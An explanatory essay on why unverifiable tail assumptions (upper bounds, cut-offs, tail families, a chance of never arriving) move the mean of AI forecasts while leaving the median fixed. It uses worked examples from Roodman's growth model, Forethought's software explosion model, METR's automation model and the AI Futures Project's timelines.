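# How Unverifiable Tail Assumptions Drive the Mean Outputs of AI Forecasting Models

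## Why can a forecast's mean move while its median stays put?

Researchers use quantitative models to forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some level of ability, how fast it will improve, how much it will add to economic growth and how much damage it might do. These models usually produce a probability distribution, which is a range of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Readers mostly see one number from it, usually the mean or the median. The mean, or expected value, is the average of all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall below or above. In many AI forecasts the two are far apart, and an assumption about very unlikely outcomes can change the mean a lot while barely changing the median.

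Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI milestone is equally likely to arrive in 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 17 or 30 years. The mean is 9 years, and the median is 6, halfway between the two middle values, 5 and 7. If the forecaster then changes only the slowest case, from 30 years to 300, the mean rises to 36 years, which is longer than nine of the ten outcomes. The median is still 6 because the two middle values haven't changed.

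A distribution with one short side and one long side is skewed. Waiting times tend to be skewed because a wait can't be shorter than zero but has no obvious maximum. Forecasters describe the long side with percentiles. The 90th percentile is the value below which 90% of the probability lies, and the median is the 50th percentile. A quantile is a percentile expressed as a fraction, so the 90th percentile is the 0.9 quantile. The tail is the part of the distribution beyond some extreme percentile, here usually the 90th or the 99th. In the example, the tail beyond the 90th percentile is a single outcome, the only one the forecaster changed.

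Real forecasts have far more than ten outcomes, and many come from Monte Carlo models. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) traces the method to the 1940s. The modeller chooses a distribution for each uncertain input, such as the growth rate of computing power or the amount of research a milestone needs. A computer then draws one value at random for each input and calculates the output. It repeats this thousands of times, and the collected outputs are the forecast.

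Multiplying inputs produces skew even when nobody intended it. Suppose the product of three inputs has a middle value of 1. If all three inputs come out at twice their middle values, the product is 8, which is 7 above the middle. If all three come out at half, the product is 1/8, which is less than 1 below it. EPA suggests trying a lognormal distribution for a quantity that is the product of many random factors, meaning that the quantity's logarithm follows the bell curve.

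### The mean as an area

There is a second way to calculate a mean, and it makes the effect of the tail easier to see. For every value x, ask how likely the outcome is to exceed x, and plot the answers. This is the exceedance curve. It starts at or near 1 on the left and falls towards zero on the right. For any quantity that can't be negative, the mean is exactly the area under this curve:

mean = ∫₀^∞ P(X > x) dx

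To see why, we can draw each outcome as a horizontal bar whose length is the outcome's size and whose thickness is its probability. We stack the bars with the longest at the bottom, all starting from zero. Each bar's area is the outcome times its probability, so the total area is the mean. At any point x, the stack's height is the total thickness of the bars that extend past x, which is the probability of exceeding x.

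In the ten-outcome example, the last strip of the curve has a height of 0.1 and runs from 17 to 30 years, which adds 1.3 years to the mean. If the slowest case changes from 30 years to 300, the strip extends to 300 and adds 28.3 years. The part of the curve to the left of 17 adds 7.7 years in both versions.

A very thin tail can still raise the mean if it is long enough. A 1% chance that stretches over an extra thousand years adds ten years to the mean, and so does a 0.1% chance that stretches over an extra ten thousand. The median is the point where the curve drops through one half, so redrawing the curve to the right of that point does not change the median.

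Insurers already work with such curves. Verisk, which sells catastrophe models, writes in *Modeling Fundamentals What Is AAL* that a model's loss distribution typically takes the form of an exceedance curve, and that the distribution's mean is the "average annual loss".

The area can also be infinite. If the curve falls in proportion to 1/x, every doubling of x adds the same area again, and x can double forever. Forecasts of arrival dates can produce an infinite area more simply, by giving some probability to the event never happening. The exceedance curve then levels off above zero, and the area under it has no limit. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that anyone who gives some probability to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can) never arriving has an expected arrival time that is infinite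 or undefined. The post suggests that people who quote a "timeline" mostly mean a median, which is the usual choice on forecasting sites such as Metaculus. In the ten-outcome example, changing 300 years to "never" leaves the median at 6.

### How much change each number can withstand

Statisticians worked on a closely related problem long before anyone modelled AI, because real data contain errors. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives the example of five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. Their mean is 6.29 and their median is 6.28. If somebody misplaces a decimal point and writes 63.1 for 6.31, the mean becomes 17.65, far from all five values, while the median stays at 6.28.

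The breakdown point, which Rousseeuw and Hubert call the breakdown value, is the smallest proportion of observations that someone would have to replace with bad values to move a statistic as far as they liked. For the mean of n observations it is 1/n, because one sufficiently extreme value is enough, and in a large sample that is practically zero. For the median it is about 50%. No sensible measure of the middle can do better, because once the bad values outnumber the good ones, we can't tell them apart.

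The influence function, a related tool, suits forecasts better because a forecast is a distribution, not a set of measurements. *A method for sparse and robust independent component analysis* (2025) describes it as measuring how much an infinitely small change in the distribution at one point can change a statistic. A small finite change illustrates the idea. If we add a new outcome with a probability of 1% to any forecast and shrink all the other probabilities slightly to make room, the mean moves by 1% of the distance between the new outcome and the old mean. That is ten years if the new outcome lies a thousand years beyond the old mean, and ten thousand years if it lies a million beyond. The median moves to the old 50.5th percentile whether the new outcome is a century or a million years away.

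Unlike a misplaced decimal point, the forecast of 300 years may be deliberate, and it may be right. The median resists recording errors, but for the same reason it stays unchanged when someone learns something true and important about the tail. Rousseeuw and Hubert warn against simply deleting outliers, since these can reflect unusual circumstances rather than errors.

### How much of the mean sits in the tail

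The tail share measures how exposed a particular mean is. It is the fraction of the mean that comes from outcomes beyond a stated percentile. Statisticians also call it the quantile contribution, and Maleki Almani (2025), in *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics*, applies it to totals such as income or energy. For the top fraction p of outcomes, Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, define it as

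tail share = p × (average outcome within the top fraction p) ÷ mean

In the ten-outcome example, the slowest outcome accounts for 33% of the mean if it takes 30 years (0.1 × 30 ÷ 9) and 83% if it takes 300 years (0.1 × 300 ÷ 36).

For smooth distributions, how much the tail contributes to the mean depends on the tail family, the mathematical shape of the tail. The exponential distribution, which describes the wait for something that has the same chance of happening every year, is a mild case. Its top 1% supplies about 6% of the mean. Maleki Almani defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if its exceedance curve falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Lognormal and Pareto distributions both meet this definition.

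A lognormal has one number that governs its spread, σ, the standard deviation of the outcome's logarithm. Its mean is e^(σ²/2) times its median, so the gap between the two widens quickly as σ grows. To get the tail share, turn the chosen percentile into a normal score z, the number of standard deviations above the centre at which that percentile falls on a bell curve. For the 99th percentile z is about 2.33. *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019) gives the fraction of the total that lies below the percentile as Φ(z − σ), where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. What is left over for the tail is therefore

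tail share = Φ(σ − z)

In the formula, weighting each outcome by its size shifts the bell curve right by σ, so more of the curve lies past the cutoff at z. The top 1% of outcomes supplies Φ(−1.33), or about 9%, of the mean when σ = 1, and Φ(−0.33), or about 37%, when σ = 2.

In a Pareto tail the chance of exceeding x falls as x to the power −α, where α is the tail index and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If the whole distribution has this shape, starting from some minimum value, the top fraction p begins at the minimum times p^(−1/α), and Taleb and Douady show that its share of the mean is

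tail share = p^(1 − 1/α)

The top 1% of outcomes contribute about 22% of the mean at α = 1.5 and 66% at α = 1.1. Their share approaches 100% as α falls towards 1, and the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. The median changes much less. With a minimum of one year, the median rises from 1.6 years at α = 1.5 to 1.9 at α = 1.1 and 2 at α = 1, while the mean rises from 3 years to 11 and then becomes infinite.

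| Distribution | 99th percentile ÷ median | Mean ÷ median | Share of the mean from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6.6 | 1.4 | 6% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 10 | 1.6 | 9% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 105 | 7.4 | 37% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 14 | 1.9 | 22% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 35 | 5.9 | 66% |

The lognormal with σ = 2 has the most extreme 99th percentile in the table, but the Pareto with α = 1.1 has a much larger share of its mean coming from above its 99th percentile. The mean depends a good deal on how the curve continues past the 99th percentile, as well as on where that percentile lies.

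Monte Carlo runs tend to understate the tail's contribution to the mean. Taleb and Douady simulated a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, where the true share of the top 1% is 66%. Their median estimate of that share was 46% with samples of 10,000 draws and 59% with 100 million. The estimates fall short because part of the mean comes from outcomes so rare that most runs never produce one. More draws eventually fix this, and EPA advises analysts to run more simulations than they think they need and to check whether the mean and the tails stabilize. But the modeller can't learn from extra draws whether 1.1 was the right value for α.

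Uncertainty about α raises the expected tail share. Taleb and Douady prove that the tail share is a convex function of α, so lowering α raises the share by more than increasing α by the same amount reduces it. If α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the top 1% supplies 46% of the total in the first case and 13% in the second. The average is 30%, compared with 22% at α = 1.5.

### Bounds, cut-offs and tail shapes

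Three kinds of assumption determine how much the tail contributes to the mean. One is an upper bound, which is a claim that the outcome cannot exceed some value, as when a modeller holds that no economy could grow by more than a certain percentage a year. Modellers sometimes impose a bound without intending to. EPA cites the observation that a model which draws its inputs from past data in the usual way can't generate a value outside the range of those data, so the largest value on record becomes a ceiling. EPA also says in its guidance that the range of a model's output generally depends more on the ranges of the inputs than on the shapes of their distributions.

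A modeller may apply a cut-off in the calculation without believing that larger values are impossible. The cut-off can either truncate or cap the distribution. Truncation excludes values beyond the cut-off and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Capping replaces each of those values with the cut-off itself. In the earlier example of ten outcomes, the slowest takes 300 years. If the cut-off is 100 years, truncation leaves nine outcomes with a mean of 6.7 years and a median of 5. Capping keeps all ten, counts the slowest as 100, and gives a mean of 16 and a median of 6.

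The difference persists in smoother distributions. A lognormal wait with a median of 10 years and σ = 2 has a mean of about 74 years and a 99th percentile of a little over a thousand. Truncating at that percentile lowers the mean to 47 years, while capping there lowers it to 57. Truncation lowers the median only to 9.75 years, and capping leaves it unchanged. If a modeller reports only that "we cut off the top 1%", readers can't tell whether the resulting mean is 47 or 57 years.

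The remaining assumption is the tail family, which can change the mean without changing the median. A lognormal wait with a median of 10 years and σ = 1 has a mean of 16.5 years and a 99th percentile of 102 years. Replacing only the last 1% with a Pareto tail raises the mean to 18 years with α = 1.5 and to 26 years with α = 1.1, and makes it infinite with α = 1. All four forecasts have the same percentiles up to the 99th. They differ only on waits of more than a century, and a record of a hundred comparable events would contain about one of those.

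A tail assumption is unverifiable when rival choices fit the available evidence about equally well but give materially different means. Some choices may still be more reasonable than others, since a physical limit or a plausible mechanism can favour one. The same difficulty arises outside AI. EPA notes that an analyst typically has "the least information about the input tails", and that formal tests of whether a distribution fits the data are better at rejecting bad fits than at identifying good ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the most common, is most sensitive around the median and less sensitive in the tails. Published models of AI's future contain all these kinds of bounds, cut-offs and tail families, usually with far less data behind them than a pollution study has. Statisticians have proved that no finite sample can pin down a mean without some prior restriction on the tail.

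Among people who accept this argument, some conclude that forecasters should lead with the median, because it does not depend on an assumption that nobody can check. Others conclude that forecasters should show the tail prominently, because it contains the uncertainty that matters for decisions.

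## Where do the tails and cut-offs in AI forecasting models come from?

Forecasters pick a range for each input and a formula that links the inputs to the result. If the result has a long tail, it usually comes from the formula rather than from a deliberate choice. Most long tails in models of AI's future come from multiplying uncertain factors, dividing by a growth rate that might be near zero, raising a number to an uncertain power, or letting growth increase its own rate. Some of these operations give results that nobody believes, such as infinite economic output within decades. Modellers therefore cut the tail off at some point, and the mean depends on the point they choose.

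### Multiplying, dividing and exponentiating

Multiplication is the mildest of the four. When independent factors multiply, their logarithms add, and so do the variances of those logarithms:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²

Suppose each factor is lognormal, with about two-thirds of its probability between half its median and twice its median. Its mean is then 1.27 times its median. If the factors are independent, the mean of a product of three is about twice the median. For a product of eight, the mean is nearly seven times the median, and the top 1% of outcomes account for more than a third of the mean. If three factors always rise and fall together, perhaps because they all depend on the same optimistic view of AI, the mean of their product is nearly nine times the median instead of twice.

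Division can do much more. A waiting time is a distance divided by a speed:

T = D / g

Suppose a milestone is ten doublings of AI capability away, and the forecaster thinks growth is equally likely to be at any rate between some minimum and two doublings a year. The choice of minimum hardly affects the median wait but strongly affects the mean.

| Slowest growth allowed (doublings a year) | Median wait | Mean wait |
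|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 years | 15.8 years |
| 0.01 | 10 years | 26.6 years |
| 0.001 | 10 years | 38 years |
| 0 | 10 years | infinite |

The last row is an example of a general rule. If the probability density of the growth rate at zero is f(0), and f(0) is above zero, then for long waits

P(T > t) ≈ f(0) × D / t

This is a Pareto tail with α = 1, the threshold at which the mean becomes infinite. A forecaster gets this result by treating very slow growth as no less likely, per unit of range, than fast growth, even without believing in zero growth.

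The shape of the distribution matters as much as its endpoints. If the forecaster keeps the range from 0 to 2 but makes the probability density rise linearly from zero at 0 to a peak at 1, then fall linearly to zero at 2, the median wait is still 10 years and the mean is 13.9 years. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the slowest, fastest and middle growth rates while one has a finite mean wait and the other an infinite one.

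Exponentiation comes in when a growth rate is uncertain and the forecaster asks what level it leads to after T years:

Y = Y₀ × e^(gT)

If g is normally distributed with standard deviation s, Y is lognormal with σ = sT, and its mean is e^((sT)²/2) times its median. If s is five percentage points a year, the mean is 1.13 times the median after ten years, 3.1 times after thirty and 23 times after fifty.

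AI forecasters often measure progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, which puts their uncertainty in an exponent from the start. Suppose the number of orders of magnitude still to come follows an exponential distribution, which counted as a mild tail earlier, with a mean of m. The resulting multiplier, 10 to that power, has a Pareto tail with

α = 1 / (m × ln 10)

The mean multiplier is therefore infinite once m reaches 0.43. Forecasts of AI software can involve gains of ten orders of magnitude. At that scale an exponential tail is far too thick to give a finite mean, so the forecaster has to assume a much thinner tail or an upper bound to get one.

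### Growth that speeds itself up

In ordinary exponential growth, the growth rate stays the same however large the quantity becomes. If the growth rate rises with size, the equation is

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B), with B above zero

and its solution is

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

The expression in the brackets reaches zero at t = y₀^(−B) / (sB), where y becomes infinite. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted this equation to two thousand years of world population data. Their fit gave an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, a date evidently chosen as a joke. Population growth has since fallen to about half its 1968 peak.

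Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, using estimates that go back to 10,000 BCE. He added randomness, so that the same starting point can lead to many histories:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The s term is reinvested output, whose effect grows faster than the economy. The δ term is depreciation, and dW is a random shock at each instant, so the wheel might be invented a thousand years early in one run and never in another. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When the model starts from actual 2019 output, the median year of what he calls the explosion, when output becomes infinite, is 2047.

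Roodman (2020) writes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that he had hoped randomness would make the explosion possible but not inevitable. But the chance that a path from 2019 never explodes came out at about 1 in 10^69.

Let q be the chance that output has exploded to infinity by some date. Expected output at that date includes q times infinity, so it is infinite for any q above zero, while the median stays finite as long as q is below one half. In Roodman's equations, q is above zero for every date after the starting point, so expected output for 2020 was already infinite when forecast from 2019. The median also becomes infinite after 2047.

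The mean is infinite even without the exploded histories. Shortly before an explosion, output is proportional to the remaining time raised to the power −1/B. A history therefore exceeds a huge value y only if its explosion is less than a certain time away, and that time is proportional to y^(−B). The chance of exceeding y therefore also falls as y^(−B), which is a Pareto tail with α = 0.55, and a finite mean requires α above 1.

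The mean explosion date is also infinite, for the opposite reason. Roodman assigns a date of infinity to paths that never explode. This is harmless when he calculates a median, but it makes the mean infinite, because even a probability of 10^−69 multiplied by infinity is infinity.

Roodman doesn't cap the fitted model. He plots percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories, reports the median date, and discusses what the infinity could mean. He argues that it arises partly because the model uses infinitely small time steps. Real investment and invention take time to spread, and an approximation that works at 1% growth a year may fail at 1% an hour. When a computer simulates such an economy in finite steps, output never reaches infinity, and the program stops when the numbers become too large to store. If a modeller averaged such runs, the computer's number format would set the upper bound, about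 10^308 in standard arithmetic.

Roodman also discusses a more meaningful limit, natural resources. The flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior effectively caps what an economy on Earth can produce, but the usual growth equations leave this out. He added resources to a separate model with several inputs and no randomness. Output still exploded when resources were a fixed input. When economic activity used them up, resources plummeted as the explosion approached, and output fell to zero. He hopes that this is unrealistic, partly because people would respond to the shortage. He interprets the infinities more broadly as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could go sharply up or down.

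Physical limits could end this tail in at least two ways, collapse or a plateau, and the two give very different means. Suppose the chance of an explosion by some date is 10%. If those histories end in collapse, they add nothing to expected output. If they level off at a thousand times today's output, they add a hundred times today's output, and if they level off at a million times, they add a hundred thousand times. Physics supports the existence of a cap, but Roodman gives no figure for it.

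### A ceiling on software

A forecaster can also build the cap into the model. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, does this for a narrower feedback loop. It simulates what might happen once AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. The AI improves software, which here includes algorithms, data and training methods. Better software amounts to more AI labour, which improves the software further. The simulation holds computing power constant.

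The key parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Each doubling takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p measures how much it helps to have more researchers working in parallel. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Forethought's median values are r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, and the first doubling takes about eleven days. Every later doubling then takes 3.4% less time than the previous one. If that continued, software would become infinitely good in eleven months.

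Forethought prevents this by lowering r a little at every doubling, so that it reaches zero when software hits a ceiling. At the median value of r, progress stops accelerating about a sixth of the way to that ceiling. The ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point. Effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought also describes this range as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

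Forethought's range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude for improvement in training efficiency is the sum of two estimates. The first is the improvement needed to match human learning. Forethought guesses that training the first such AI will take 10^28 calculations, against about 10^24 for everything a human brain does while learning over a lifetime. That gap is four orders of magnitude, which Forethought widens to between two and six. The second estimate is how much more efficient than a human's learning could become. The brain sees very little data for its size, which might be worth a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better data might be worth 3 to 300, freedom from the brain's physical constraints 3 to 100, and fundamentally better learning algorithms 3 to 30. With three smaller items, the low guesses multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high guesses to about 14. Forethought considered 14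 extremely high and suspected some double counting, so it reduced the upper figure to 10.

That reduction from 14 to 10 is a reasonable judgement, but it isn't based on any measurement, and its effect depends entirely on the units. The table shows the ceiling under Forethought's range, under a range with a slightly higher upper end, and without the reduction.

| Range (orders of magnitude) | Mean, in orders of magnitude | Median multiplier | Mean multiplier |
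|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 16 | 11 | 10^11 | 4.3 × 10^14 |
| 6 to 18 | 12 | 10^12 | 3.6 × 10^16 |
| 6 to 20 | 13 | 10^13 | 3.1 × 10^18 |

Raising the upper end of the range from 16 to 18 orders of magnitude raises the mean order of magnitude by one, or 9%. It also raises the median multiplier tenfold and the mean multiplier 83-fold. Under the original range, the top tenth of the distribution accounts for 90% of the mean multiplier.

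It is legitimate to average either the orders of magnitude or the multipliers. Forethought assumes that each doubling of effective compute adds about as much capability as the last, which is a good reason to average the orders of magnitude. Someone who wanted to know how many AI workers the same computers could run would average the multipliers instead. Using the median avoids this choice, because it is the same outcome on either scale.

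These figures describe the ceiling, not the model's output. In most runs software slows down well before it gets there. Forethought also avoids means when it reports results, and gives the probability of passing certain thresholds instead:

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of it within one year | Chance of it within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

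Extreme runs can't inflate a threshold probability the way they can inflate a mean, because a run that passes ten years counts the same whether it reaches eleven or a million. But the ceiling still affects the probabilities for thresholds near it. No run can contain more than 16 years of progress, so the model assigns zero probability to 30 years of progress in one year. Forethought acknowledges that the model probably underestimates the tails in both directions, because it leaves out radical new methods and the possibility that current ones stop working.

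After publication, critics asked why better learning algorithms should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 and not 300 or three million, since known physical limits barely constrain the number. One author agreed that the real uncertainty was wider than the simulated range. He said the list was still informative, partly because ten orders of magnitude is already a very large gain by the standards of most technologies. He also reran the model, extending the room for improvement beyond human learning from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years in one year rose by roughly ten percentage points, and the chance of more than fifteen years in four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

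### Automation that stops just short of 100%

Another route to infinity runs through the share of research that AI can do. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks almost instantly and humans do the rest, human labour goes further by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

At 50% automation the factor is 2, at 99% it is 100, and at 100% it is infinite.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note that Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, uses this formula. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In Kwa's model f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never gets there. With that curve, the speed-up equals

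1 + (effective compute ÷ E)^v

where E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work and v is how quickly automation follows from better AI. The uncertain v is an exponent, so this is the exponentiation problem again.

Kwa stops each trajectory at 99.9999% automation for numerical stability, where the speed-up is a million. Suppose that at some date 99 runs out of 100 have an average speed-up of 300 and the other has passed the cut-off. The mean is 300 if the modeller drops that run and about 10,300 if the modeller counts it at the cut-off value. With a cut-off of 99.99%, the second figure would be about 400, and with 99.999999%, if the run got that far, it would be about a million. A cut-off chosen for numerical stability would therefore act as an assumption about the future of AI when the runs are averaged, even though the modeller wouldn't intend it as one.

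This matters little in Kwa's note, because METR reports a median date and typical ranges, such as 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. The model also limits the effect, because research output depends on labour raised to a power between about 0.1 and 0.35. Even a millionfold speed-up therefore multiplies output by no more than about 130 if nothing else changes.

Kwa built the model as a simpler version of the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project uses to forecast the Automated Coder, its milestone for AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. According to METR, the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and Kwa's has 8. The AI Futures Model starts from the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which can grow faster than exponentially until the Automated Coder arrives. A second phase then covers AI that is better than humans at judging which research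 to do, and follows progress up to the physical limits of intelligence. The AI Futures Model's automation curve levels off by default at 105%, a figure Kwa calls somewhat arbitrary, so AI reaches full automation of coding at a definite level of ability.

Full automation doesn't make progress infinite there, because the modellers treat labour and computing power as complements: with a fixed supply of computers, extra labour eventually stops helping. A standard formula for this is

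R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R is research output, L is labour, C is computing power and ρ measures how well one can replace the other. The equal weights are for illustration. When ρ is below zero and C stays at 1, unlimited labour can raise R only to 2^(−1/ρ). The AI Futures Project's median estimate of ρ is −0.15, which gives a ceiling of about 100. At −0.3 the ceiling is 10, and at −0.05 it is a million. At zero there is no ceiling, and according to Kwa the project's plausible range includes zero. Kwa himself uses zero. He points out that the balance between labour and computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he models, so the choice has little effect on his dates. It would have a large effect on the mean of anything that depends on research output far beyond that period.

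### Bounded inputs and random caps

A modeller can also remove the tail before the simulation starts. Kwa draws each uncertain parameter from a triangular distribution, which gives no probability to values outside a set minimum and maximum. For example, the slowness of automation, 1/v, ranges from 1.5 to 4.2. Computing power and the number of human researchers follow fixed schedules. METR states that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. Those exceptions make up the long tail of late arrival dates, and the model's bounds and schedules exclude them.

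The same practice is common in loss models. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) estimates what a company might lose in a year if criminals poison the data behind an AI hiring system. Every input has a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. The ranges include 1 to 10 attempts a year, $1,000 to $8,000 in lost productivity per successful attempt, and $4,000 to $14,000 for any fines and judgments. A thousand simulated years give a mean loss of $55,884, a 10th percentile of $30,743 and a 90th percentile of $87,879.

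This mean looks well behaved because the inputs cap the annual loss at $220,000, the total for ten successful attacks at the maximum cost. A $10 million lawsuit has zero probability in the model. A 1% annual chance of such a lawsuit would add $100,000 to the mean, nearly tripling it.

Enríquez then cuts the distribution again. He finds the simulated losses unstable at both ends, so he keeps only those between the 10th and 90th percentiles and reports the 95th percentile of what remains, $81,589, as the worst annual loss at 95% confidence. But the 95th percentile of the middle 80% is only the 86th percentile of the original distribution, so the reported loss is smaller than the original 90th percentile. The ends were unstable because a thousand runs contain few extreme years. Running more simulations would have reduced the instability without discarding the years that a measure of bad outcomes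 is supposed to describe.

A modeller who is unsure where to put a cap might draw it at random. Take the length of an AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. Suppose the modeller caps this period in each run at two years, five years, ten years or infinity, with equal probability. This shortens most of the long runs. But if 4% of runs would stall forever without a cap, a quarter of those still have no cap, so 1% of all runs are infinitely long and the mean is infinite.

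Replacing infinity with a thousand years would make the mean finite, and those 1% of runs would contribute ten years to it. Replacing infinity with twenty years would cut their contribution to about ten weeks. The median would be the same in all three versions, provided it was originally below two years.

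## How far can the tail move the mean arrival date of advanced AI?

Forecasters rarely publish a mean arrival date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the three summaries the group uses, none of which is a mean: the most likely year, the median, and the date its model gives when every input is set to its median. We can still calculate a mean from a published forecast, but the result depends heavily on what we assume about dates beyond the last percentile given.

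### One forecast with several endings

In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gave mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085 as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the arrival of the Automated Coder. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that, with Lifland's inputs, the model put the median in late 2030 and the 90th percentile in 2062. Lifland then moved the median later, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and omits possible shortages of training data, and raised the 90th percentile to 2085 by judgement. The model's creators say they would not confidently extrapolate its trend in the length of coding tasks for thirty years, although their simulations run into the 2050s and beyond.

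Newer forecasts have superseded this one, so it is useful only as an example. By April 2026, Lifland's median had moved to mid 2030 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers, a later milestone than the Automated Coder, would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development.

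To calculate a mean from the December forecast, we can measure each wait from the start of 2026. The three percentiles become 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years. The values in between have to come from interpolation. Log-linear interpolation makes the wait grow by a constant percentage from one percentile to the next, which suits a quantity that runs from months to decades. Between two percentiles with waits a and b, it gives an average wait of

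(b − a) / ln(b/a)

This is 3.4 years between the 10th and 50th percentiles and 23.8 years between the 50th and 90th. If we spread the earliest tenth evenly over the first 1.5 years, its average is 0.75 years. The lower 90% of the forecast then contributes

0.1 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 3.4 + 0.4 × 23.8 ≈ 11.0 years

to the mean. The last tenth starts at 59 years, and its shape is up to us. For a Pareto tail with index α above 1, the average wait within that tenth is 59 × α/(α − 1), so

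mean wait ≈ 11.0 + 5.9 × α/(α − 1)

| Shape of the last 10% | Chance of no Automated Coder by 2144, if there is none by 2085 | Mean wait | Mean date | Share of the mean from the last 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ending in 2100 | 0% | 17.6 years | 2043.6 | 38% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 13% | 19.8 years | 2045.8 | 45% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 25% | 22.8 years | 2048.8 | 52% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 35% | 28.7 years | 2054.7 | 62% |
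| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 47% | 75.9 years | 2101.9 | 86% |
| Pareto, α = 1 or less | 50% or more | infinite | none | – |

All six forecasts are identical up to 2085, and the median is 2032.5 in every row. But the mean date ranges from about 2044 to about 2102 and then becomes undefined.

The second column shows that the forecasters in the lower rows disagree about very little. If the wait has already lasted 59 years, to 2085, the chance that it lasts 118 years, to 2144, is 35% with α = 1.5 and 47% with α = 1.1. Seen from the start of 2026, the chance that nobody will have built an Automated Coder by 2144 is 3.5% in the first case and 4.7% in the second. It is hard to imagine an argument about AI that would settle which chance is right, but the choice moves the mean date by 47 years. The later mean is also a strange summary of its forecast, which gives the Automated Coder a 92% chance of arriving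 before that date.

The choice of interpolation also affects the mean, but only within limits. A straight-line interpolation would have added about four years. Under any method, the lower 90% must contribute between 3.2 and 26.4 years, because every outcome in it lies between two known values. The last 10% must contribute at least 5.9 years, and its contribution has no maximum. Lifland's three percentiles therefore imply a mean date no earlier than 2035 but set no upper limit on it.

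Lifland's increase to the 90th percentile also made the mean date later, which the median doesn't show. If we restore the model's 90th percentile of 2062, keep the median at 2032.5 and use a Pareto tail with α = 2, the mean falls from 2048.8 to 2041.5, a difference of about seven years.

A modeller might instead fit a standard curve to the whole forecast. A lognormal distribution that passes through Lifland's median and 90th percentile has σ = 1.72 and a mean wait of about 29 years, which puts the mean date around 2055. The log-logistic distribution looks similar but ends in a Pareto tail:

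P(T > t) = 1 / (1 + (t/m)^β)

Here m is the median and β is the tail index. Fitting the same two points gives β = ln 9 / ln(59/6.5) = 0.996, which is below 1, so the mean is infinite.

The lognormal and log-logistic curves are close up to the 90th percentile. Their 75th percentiles are 2046.8 and 2045.6, respectively, and their 10th percentiles are both about nine months earlier than Lifland's. By the 99th percentile, the wait is about 360 years under the lognormal and about 650 under the log-logistic. The log-logistic mean would have been finite if Lifland had given a 90th percentile of 2084 instead of 2085. β would then have been 1.004 and the mean wait about 1,700 years.

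### The chance that it never arrives

So far every version of the forecast has assumed that the Automated Coder arrives eventually. Any chance that it never does, even one in a billion, makes the mean infinite.

Most published forecasts don't include an explicit probability that advanced AI will never arrive. In the December 2025 post, Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. If AGI arrived in 2060 on average in those cases, they would add two years to the mean wait. If it arrived in 2200 on average, they would add ten. If one of the six percentage points is the chance that AGI never arrives, the mean is infinite. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which the AI Futures Project records as around the end of 2030, would be the same in all these cases.

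The tail also depends on which obstacles the forecaster includes. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not been clear whether its forecasts allowed for events such as governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials had implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed that they did not. The group now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which removes events such as a lasting ban from the tail. Averaging the earlier forecasts would have mixed tails that included such events with tails that didn't.

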